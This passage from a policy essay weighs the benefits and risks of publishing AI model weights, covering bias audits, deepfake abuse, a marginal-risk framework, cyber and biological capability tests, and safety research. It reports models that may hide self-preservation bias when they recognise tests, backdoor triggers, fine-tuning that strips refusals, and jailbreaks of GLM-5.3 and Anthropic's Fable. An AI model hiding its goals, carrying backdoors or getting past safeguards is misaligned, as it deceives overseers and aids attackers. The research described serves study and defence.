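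Correcting the bias inside the model needed weights. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations for each group and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, that corresponds to race. They then moved every activation *v* to the midpoint between the groups, *b*, along that direction:

*v′* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*

This cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in the four open models tested. It also worked when a model inferred race from membership of a college's alumni network. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer using an open model could make this correction itself, but a customer of a closed model would have to ask the developer.

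The researchers could not establish where the bias came from. They suspected the language about diversity in Meta's text, but removing it made little difference. Tracing the bias further back would require the training data.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat matched résumés differently? | Hosted access |
| Does its written reasoning mention race or gender? | Hosted access |
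| Do its activations contain a race signal that can change decisions? | Weights |
| Does neutralising that signal reduce the gap? | Weights |
| Which training examples produced the bias? | Training data and details of the training |
| Does the employer's own tool treat applicants fairly? | Access to that tool, including the employer's instructions and filters |

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no gap. Outsiders could detect these changes through hosted access, without OpenAI's weights. The gaps are much smaller than the largest ones Karvonen and Marks found, which suggests that a good result under one set of instructions is weak evidence of a good result under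 another.

### Lending audits that depended on open weights

A model can pass a test with matched applications and still carry information that could make it discriminate. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. (Both work at the Bank of England but speak only for themselves.) Gemma approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names, so it would pass an ordinary audit. But the average difference between the model's activations (its internal values) for the two groups grew through nearly all of its 48 layers, or successive stages of calculation, and almost vanished in the last.

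To test whether this difference affected decisions, the researchers took 32 approved applications with white names and added multiples of the difference to the activations in Gemma's middle layers. At the highest setting, 40 times the average difference, almost all the approvals became denials. This shows that information about race could change Gemma's decisions, but a name normally changes the activations much less, so the equal approval rates are still better evidence of how Gemma treats applicants. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the effect was strongest for applications with Black names, and in Meta's Llama 3.1, the method did not reliably change decisions.

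I find another of their tests more worrying, in which a second language model searched for instructions that would lead Gemma to discriminate. Under one set of instructions, Gemma approved 38% of applications with white names and 10% of those with Black names. These instructions told Gemma to consider names but did not mention race. A lender could write something similar without meaning to discriminate. But the search needed only Gemma's answers and their probabilities, which the developer of a closed model could supply through hosted access.

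*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models from 2024 on loan decisions, stating each applicant's race. On average, the models gave Black applicants worse loan decisions than white applicants with the same finances. Adjusting the models' activations reduced the gap in loan terms by about a third on average. Cook and Kazinnik chose open models partly because a hosted model can change without notice, which may make a test impossible to repeat. Being able to repeat a test matters when a developer disputes an auditor's findings.

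### The rights groups' comments

Two days after the joint letter, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed separate comments with NTIA for itself and three other groups: the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Center for American Progress and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which had also signed the letter. The four groups agreed that weights help outsiders investigate a model, especially alongside samples of its data, but they were more guarded about how much openness can do.

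They attributed many discriminatory harms to training data and designers' choices. One example was a score that the federal prison system uses to predict reoffending. Its designers counted rearrests and returns to custody as reoffending, so the score partly reflects whom the police choose to arrest. An auditor needs to know how the designers defined reoffending and could not learn that from the weights alone.

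The groups also insisted that calling a system open should not exempt it from regulation. They said an employer that screens applicants with an open model should have the same duties as one using a closed model, including independent audits, and that nobody should use a biased system. They wanted any duties on developers of open models to fit their limited role. They also warned that large companies may benefit from outsiders' work on an open model and then stop publishing. The joint letter had focused more on preventing broad restrictions on weights.

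Another of their examples was a lawsuit, since settled, over a chatbot that allegedly turned away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The obvious way to check such a chatbot is to talk to it, since the underlying weights don't include the landlord's instructions, data or filters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always be able to query the system itself, because its answers are direct evidence of how it behaves.

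### Neglected communities and private data

There is much less evidence that open models help neglected communities. The idea is plausible, since speakers of a neglected language could fine-tune an open model without persuading a company that they are a worthwhile market. *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) argues that openness lets technologists and community leaders build tools for local needs. But its examples are not AI models. One is OpenCellular, a project to help places without mobile coverage set up their own networks. The joint letter gives no example. A neglected community may also lack the chips, skilled people, or text in its language that it would need.

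Open models may also protect privacy. Cook and Kazinnik expect banks to run them in-house to keep data away from outside companies, and a legal aid office might do the same. But organizations that choose a cheaper hosting company instead still hand over their data. Running the model in-house also doesn't protect borrowers from a bank that discriminates, because the bank still has their files.

### Sexual images made with open models

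Running models locally also hides abuse. People have used open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent, and most of the victims are women and girls. The joint letter does not mention this harm.

Two image generators released in 2022 allow a rough comparison of closed and open models. In April OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a closed model, and said it had filtered sexual images from the training data and blocked explicit requests. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people (*Video Deepfake Abuse*). In August Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily switch off. DreamBooth, a technique for teaching such a model a person's appearance from three to five photographs, followed a month later. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion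 became effective tools for making sexual images of real people.

The two differed in more than openness. Stability AI had trained its model on LAION-5B, a collection of web images that included child abuse material. Kamachee and colleagues blame the harm on the combination of poorly filtered data, weak safeguards and open weights, and argue that developers and hosting sites could do much to reduce it. Outside researchers discovered the abuse material by examining the dataset, so the case also supports open training data.

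The abuse has since become widespread. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined in detail, 96% targeted women. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that an offender can adapt a model to depict a specific child with 20 to 30 images and as little as 15 minutes of training. The resulting file is small and works offline, so it is very hard to detect or remove. In the first half of 2026 the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated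 Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

These counts don't separate open models from closed ones. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that the spread of open video models in 2025 "may also have contributed" to the rise, and that the totals partly depend on where its analysts look. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little systematic data on how common AI-generated intimate images are. Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan 2.x, a family of open models, accounted for 94% of the sexual AI videos they could attribute on Civitai, a popular site for sharing models. But Wan 2.x also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual ones, so much of its share reflects its general popularity.

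Closed products can cause the same harm. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reported that X restricted its chatbot Grok in January 2026 after users had it sexualise pictures of women and children. However, X could change Grok for all its users, while Stability AI could not change copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded. Trivedi and Meysenburg, who support open models, accept that these models have added a measurable harm in the case of child abuse imagery.

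That is a strong argument against publishing image and video models without serious safeguards, but a much weaker one against publishing a language model that cannot make pictures. Free Press Journal reports that Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model to produce child abuse images or to distribute such a model. The law targets the abuse directly, as the joint letter's signatories generally preferred, but police will struggle to find people who work offline.

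### Could approved auditors replace publication?

If auditing were the only benefit of openness, developers could give approved auditors access and keep the weights private. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Auditors could send their tests to the developer's servers, which would run them on the model without releasing the weights. In principle, this permits every white-box method the researchers list except copying the model. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, both used in financial auditing, would reduce the risk of leaks.

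Approved auditors could also see training data and internal test results, which most open-weight releases leave out. This access could be more useful than published weights for finding the cause of a bias. A law could require it for closed models too, whereas publication covers only the models that developers choose to release.

The value of an audit depends heavily on who approves the auditors and what they may see. Developers have an interest in limiting both the choice of auditors and their access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. When they wrote, AI auditing had no widely accepted norms, and nobody had worked out how to make remote access both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit. Governments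 can appoint auditors themselves, as Britain is doing for child abuse imagery by allowing designated bodies such as the IWF to test models.

Published weights let people investigate a model without asking permission. Tripathy and Buckmann did not need Google's approval to look for hidden bias in Gemma. Karvonen and Marks report the internal correction only for open models, none of them from Anthropic, where Marks works. If access required approval, a journalist or a small housing group that suspects bias might wait a long time for it, and other researchers could not easily check an approved auditor's findings. Approved access also would not help a legal aid office that wants to keep its files in-house, or a community that wants to adapt a model to its own language.

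The three audits that examined the internals of models used models with 7 billion to 104 billion weights, far smaller than Kimi K3. A restriction on only the very largest models would not have prevented any of these audits. Approved access looks most useful for those largest models, because findings from smaller models may not apply to them and publishing their weights is likely to be riskier.

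## How much extra risk does publishing a model's weights add?

Criminals can already use search engines, hacking tools and closed chatbots. NTIA and the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted policy to depend on an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond these existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a six-step procedure. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or promote open models, such as Meta and the Open Source Initiative, and three of them (Liang, Song and Narayanan) signed the joint letter a month later. But the procedure can also produce results that count against a release, as it did for image generators.

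### The six steps, with an example

An assessor applies the procedure to one kind of misuse at a time. The example below is about scam emails, and all its numbers are invented.

1. The threat. The assessor names the attackers, their resources and the harm. Here, small criminal groups email company staff and trick them into paying fake invoices. The harm is the number of frauds completed in a year.
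2. The existing risk. The assessor estimates the harm in a world without open models. Criminals send 10 million emails a year. With older tools, one in 500 of the emails that get read persuades someone to pay. Closed chatbots improve the writing and raise this to one in 400.
3. The existing defences. Spam filters stop 95% of the emails, and banks block half of the payments. (Kapoor and colleagues note that filters can catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it.) Criminals complete 500 frauds a year with older tools, or 625 if they also have closed chatbots.
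4. The evidence of marginal risk. Open models write no better than closed ones, but no developer can cut off a criminal who uses them too much. The criminals send 12 million emails and complete 750 frauds, so the marginal risk is 125 frauds a year.
5. The ease of defending against the new risk. If banks check payments more carefully and block 60% of them, frauds fall to 600, fewer than before open models arrived. The same checks would have cut frauds to 500 in a world without open models, so the marginal risk shrinks only to 100.
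6. The uncertainties and assumptions. Suppose banks still block half of the payments, but open models vary the emails enough that filters stop 94% of them instead of 95%. Criminals then complete 900 frauds, and the marginal risk more than doubles to 275.

| Tools available to criminals | Emails sent | Emails read | Attempted payments | Frauds completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools only | 10 million | 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
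| Older tools and closed chatbots | 10 million | 500,000 | 1,250 | 625 |
| All of these and open models | 12 million | 600,000 | 1,500 | 750 |

Absolute risk can look much larger than marginal risk. If open models wrote 8 million of the 12 million emails, they played a part in 500 of the 750 frauds. But removing open models would prevent only 125 frauds, because most of the criminals would go back to closed chatbots. The marginal risk also depends on the baseline, and would be 250 frauds if open models were compared with older tools alone.

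### What the 2024 paper found

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies against the framework and found six of them incomplete. The seven studies covered scam emails, voice-cloning scams, disinformation, cyberattacks, biological weapons, intimate images made without consent, and child abuse material. In the researchers' view, the incomplete studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society, though the gaps did not make them wrong. The scores also could not show that the risk was low.

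The researchers also assessed two cases themselves, finding considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people and low marginal risk in software that automatically finds security flaws. Attackers had used such software for years, defenders could use it too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. One of their stated assumptions was that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was reasonable in February 2024, but models have since become far better at hacking, so the "low" rating should be read as applying to the models of that time.

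### What a developer gives up by publishing

The broadest review of the evidence is the second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026. Governments started the series after a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, which makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. The dilemma is sharper for open models, because publishing the weights removes three kinds of control.

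Safeguards are the first, since further training can undo a model's refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say users may even weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint work by the consultancy Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM open models. Bengio and colleagues report that removing dangerous material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. A model can still use dangerous information it never learned if a user supplies it.

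Developers also can't monitor how people use a model once its weights are published, though Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies hosting an open model for customers could still watch for abuse. The largest models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The cost of hardware gives less protection than this suggests, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

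Finally, a developer can't undo a release. Bengio and colleagues say that taking a model off hosting sites still significantly hinders casual misuse, but the developer can't make anyone who has a copy install a repaired version.

### Cyberattacks

The best recent evidence concerns hacking, because two government bodies now test open and closed models on the same tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short hacking problems and in simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind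 on cyber* measures the lag in hacking with methods that the research group Epoch AI uses to track general ability across many tests.

| Who measured | What the tests cover | Open model | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking problems | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
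| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models have been improving in jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had seen. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In 41 attempts on a test built around a web browser's code, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best closed models to between 28 and 29. K3 did complete the whole attack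 in one of ten tries, though the network was small and weakly defended, with no one watching for intruders.

GLM-5.3, which Z.AI launched in August, seems to have closed much of the gap with the April models. In Anthropic's tests, it built working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

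Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, so its account deserves some caution. In Z.AI's account, Tse and colleagues say that selected security firms examined the model first and that the weights came out only after safety checks. Both accounts can be true, because early access gives defenders a head start but does not restrain the model once the weights are public. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests.

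These tests understate one part of the marginal risk. The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but a criminal who signs up as an ordinary customer gets the safeguarded version, and Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos at all. An open model several months behind the frontier may therefore be the most capable hacking tool that some criminals can get. Open models are also often cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

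The best closed models have improved again since then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much better defended network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer models had their safeguards off, faced no human defenders, and started from a better position than AISI had intended. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one with comparable skill could be downloadable by mid-2027. However, AISI warns that we can't infer from past lags whether open models will match the latest jumps.

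Much less is known about how criminals have used open models in particular. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies showing that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyber operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence of AI-assisted cyberattack and fraud as strong. Neither finding separates open models from closed ones. AI companies can see misuse of models they host but not of models running on other people's computers, so their reports are likely to miss the misuse most relevant here. The fourth step of the framework requires evidence of such misuse, but nobody has a reliable way to collect it.

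### Biological weapons

Early evidence on biological weapons supported advocates of open models. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which using a language model did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with using the internet alone. They added that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

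Models have improved since those studies. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop such weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an international group of experts who warn that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs. Both statements are about AI in general, and the companies' tests did not establish that the models would give novices meaningful help.

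Open models were already close to closed ones in biology by August 2025, when OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also trained versions of it to be as harmful as possible, and said that these versions stayed below the level of ability it classes as high.

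Publishing gpt-oss-120b added little risk by the marginal-risk test, because people could already download models of similar ability. It is harder to say whether the first of those models added much. That would depend on how much a model that scores well on a written test helps someone in a laboratory, which none of these results measures.

Safeguards differ between models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were right.

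### Disinformation

The evidence on disinformation is thinner. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments, but this is equally true of closed and open models. Tse and colleagues identify a problem more specific to openness. A closed developer can add a hidden mark to its model's output so that others can recognise it, but someone running an open model can remove the mark, which makes a propaganda campaign harder to trace.

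Publishing a model's weights probably still adds only modest risk when the propaganda is text. A propagandist can already write posts by hand. They can also get them from a closed chatbot, because a request for a political post looks much like thousands of legitimate ones. The propagandist also needs accounts and an audience, and social media companies can act against fake accounts whichever model wrote the posts. Open models could add more risk for faked audio and video, because developers of closed models can more easily recognise and refuse a request to imitate a real person.

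### Problems with the framework

Critics accept that a comparison is necessary but worry about what it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn that the baseline rises with every release, so small increases in harm can add up. Suppose each new open model increases the yearly harm from some crime by 5% compared with the models already available. Assessors could truthfully call each increase small, yet after 15 releases the harm would have doubled.

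Something similar happened with hacking ability in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking in June, Kimi K3 beat it in July, and GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 in August. An assessor who compared each model only with the one before it would have missed much of the change. One remedy is to also compare each model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2024. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend, but also propose light checks for any open model well below the closed frontier. As the frontier rises, that rule would let through models more dangerous than the ones that worry people today.

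The framework also assesses risk at a single moment, while the consequences of publication continue. A hosted model and an open one might carry the same risk on the day of release, but if criminals find a new use for them a year later, only the hosted model's developer can respond. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an ability as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one. Z.AI's support for this stricter standard is somewhat persuasive because its own business includes publishing weights.

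The added risk of rare catastrophes is even harder to measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. On average, the release would cause 100 more deaths a year, which is a very serious harm. But the chance of seeing no such attack in 20 years is 99.8% without the release and 99.6% with it, so 20 years without an attack would be almost no evidence that the release was safe. Assessors have to rely on tests of ability and guesses about how attackers behave. If a rule required evidence of actual harm, they would never catch this risk in time.

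Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits in 2024. Their framework covers only known risks and provides no way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits or against what society loses if the model stays closed. They did not intend it as a complete rule for deciding what to publish.

### The advocates' replies

Advocates of open models object to comparing them with perfectly secure closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that defeat the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, across many kinds of request. Thieves might also steal closed weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case by December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Because closed models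 have these weaknesses, publishing a model's weights adds less risk than it would if closed models were secure. It still adds some, because the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness once someone reports it.

Advocates also prefer to block harm at a later stage. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and banks can check suspicious payments. These defences can also stop attackers who use closed models, stolen models or no AI at all, so they would be worth having even if governments restricted open weights. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well most of them work against AI-assisted threats, so these defences are a weak reason to assume that a powerful release will be safe.

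Another reply is that withholding a model achieves little if another developer publishes an equivalent one. An American company that withheld a model no better than GLM-5.3 would prevent very little crime, since criminals already have GLM-5.3, and would deprive defenders of a useful tool. This is the strongest use of the marginal-risk test, and it applies to most open releases, because most are no more capable than models people can already download. It doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a new level of dangerous ability, which should instead be compared with what criminals could get from closed services despite their safeguards.

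*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which proposes a research programme on the risks of open models, says it is unclear how much risk they add compared with closed ones. Advocates of open models see this uncertainty as a reason not to restrict publication, while opponents see it as a reason to wait, because a developer can publish a model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out. Waiting also means lost research and higher costs for users, and it delays the risk by only a few months if a rival is about to publish. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic and no comparable open model exists.

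### Training compute as a measure of risk

A law that restricts only dangerous models needs some way to identify them. President Biden's order, since revoked, relied partly on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. A common rule of thumb is that training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each training token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 6% of the threshold.

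The measure is practical because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator can check it against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Tests of dangerous abilities are only possible once a model exists, and they may understate what the model could do with more skilful prompting.

The joint letter's signatories wanted better measures than training computation, and later developments support them. According to Bengio and colleagues, much recent progress comes from work done after the initial training or from giving a model more computation while it answers. Distillation can also pass abilities to a model trained with far less computation. The clearest marginal harm so far comes from image generators, many of which are small enough to run on a phone or laptop. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have covered them, but it would have covered a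 large model trained only to forecast the weather.

These are good objections to banning the publication of models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. They are less persuasive against using compute to choose which models to examine first, since an early signal that is easy to obtain can be useful even if it misses some cases. Regulators would still need other signals for small specialised models, and they would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

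## Does openness help people make AI safer?

The marginal-risk test measures the harm that publishing a model adds. Advocates of open models reply that publication also prevents harm, for three reasons: safety researchers need weights to study, many outside examiners will find flaws that one company misses, and defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers have. The first reason has the most evidence. The second relies on a comparison with open-source software and the third on a comparison with the attackers' tools, and both comparisons hold only partly.

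### Research that needed weights

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers with hosted access can look for signs of this in the model's answers, but they can't remove that recognition and see what changes. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with two models to test whether they were hiding a bias towards their own preservation. The researchers found the pattern in the activations that corresponds to recognising a test and removed it while the models ran. If the models had been hiding the bias, the measured bias should have risen, but it didn't rise in either model.

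The researchers could not run this check on Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed Anthropic model. Haiku showed more awareness of being tested than any other model in the study (42.6%) and little self-preservation bias (12.7%), and the researchers could not tell whether it lacked the bias or hid it. The check was also not feasible for DeepSeek-R1, a very large model with public weights, so publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that outsiders can run the check.

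*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) investigates what causes test awareness. The researchers changed the activations of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, much as the lending audit did with Gemma's. Pushing the model towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its test awareness about as much as pushing it towards scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). At least in this model, then, remarks about being tested are weak evidence of scheming.

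Chinese open models have given researchers an unusual way to study lying. Their developers train them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer truthfully, so they evidently contain facts that their answers usually leave out. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen models 90 questions on such subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Most earlier studies used models trained specifically to lie, whose lies may be unusually easy to catch.

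Fine-tuning the models to be honest about unrelated subjects was among the methods that most increased truthful answers, though no method eliminated false ones. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations were good at detecting lies, but asking a model whether its own answer was true worked about as well, and customers of a closed model can also do that.

Other researchers look for backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, and then does something an attacker planned, such as writing insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response to their trigger and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models,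 though it may miss triggers that depend on context.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models by examining the weights, without running the models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switch from English to French or German when given a trigger. The researchers split the models' activations into simpler features and found some that detected the trigger almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the switch, but removing certain other features could suppress it.

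Backdoor research is a mixed argument for openness, because openness also adds to the risk of backdoors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that many people may modify an open model and pass it on, and any of them could insert harmful behaviour.

A wider survey suggests that these studies are typical in needing weights. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings that a language model extracted from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers all research on models, not only safety. Most of the findings came from measuring models and comparing the results. Most of the findings based on direct observation, or on changing something inside a model, came from open models.

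Most of the experiments above used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so, like the bias audits, they don't show that the newest and largest models must be open. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds that answering questions about the effects of training often requires the training data or copies of the model saved during training, as well as the weights.

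### Do many examiners make a model safer?

The July 2026 industry letter that Microsoft hosts compares open weights to open-source software, which it says showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Anyone can read open-source code, so more people can find a bug, fix it and share the fix, but all three steps are harder with a model.

Faults are harder to locate in a model's weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers, than in source code, where a programmer can point to the faulty line. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detection method on an open model that repeats a hateful phrase whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The method correctly suggested prompts about deployment, but none of them set off the behaviour. An examiner would know roughly where to look but not the exact trigger, which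 a programmer could read directly in ordinary code.

Examiners can also find many flaws just by using a model, even a closed one. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Open weights still give examiners more freedom, because nobody can block their accounts and they can try attacks that change the model itself. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues agree that publishing weights lets more people test and improve a model.

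Developers usually repair a model by training it further, which can hide a fault without removing it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have used fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples to undo leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

Once a fault is fixed, the repair still has to reach users. OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update by returning everyone to an earlier version. It could not do the same for its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If many products use one open model, they share its faults, and a repair helps only those whose developers adopt it.

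Ordinary software has this problem too. Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that many government and critical systems have a long "patch gap", the time between a repair becoming available and a user installing it (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). But the owner of a vulnerable computer has a reason to install the repair, whereas criminals with their own copies of a model have a reason not to repair a fault that helps them.

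The comparison with open-source software therefore works better for faults that hurt a model's own users, such as bias or bad medical advice, than for misuse. Safety tools outside the model also help more with such faults than with misuse. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia meeting on openness, argues that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model, and calls for more open safety tools. A filter can protect an honest company's customers, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone running an open model can easily switch it off.

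### The security experts' letter

The most prominent support for the claim that defenders need capable models came in a dispute over closed models. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That Sunday, a group of security experts asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the restrictions, as SC Media reported. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. By Tuesday the number had grown to nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

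Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to write "proofs of concept", which show how to exploit a software flaw. Attackers can build on these, but security teams also use them to understand and fix flaws. The signatories said other models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. In their view, the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Stamos added that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully automated attack, and Anthropic had given those only to vetted organisations.

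Some experts feared a longer-lasting effect, that AI companies trying to avoid similar orders would remove abilities defenders rely on. Katie Moussouris, a signatory who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and thought any fix would make Fable less useful to defenders.

The signatories know how security teams work, so their judgement deserves weight. But part of their argument also counts against them. If Kimi could write the same proofs of concept, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers, but defenders also had a substitute. Both Anthropic models were closed, so the letter supports publishing weights only indirectly, by showing that defenders, like other customers, can suddenly lose access to a hosted model.

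### The Hugging Face incident

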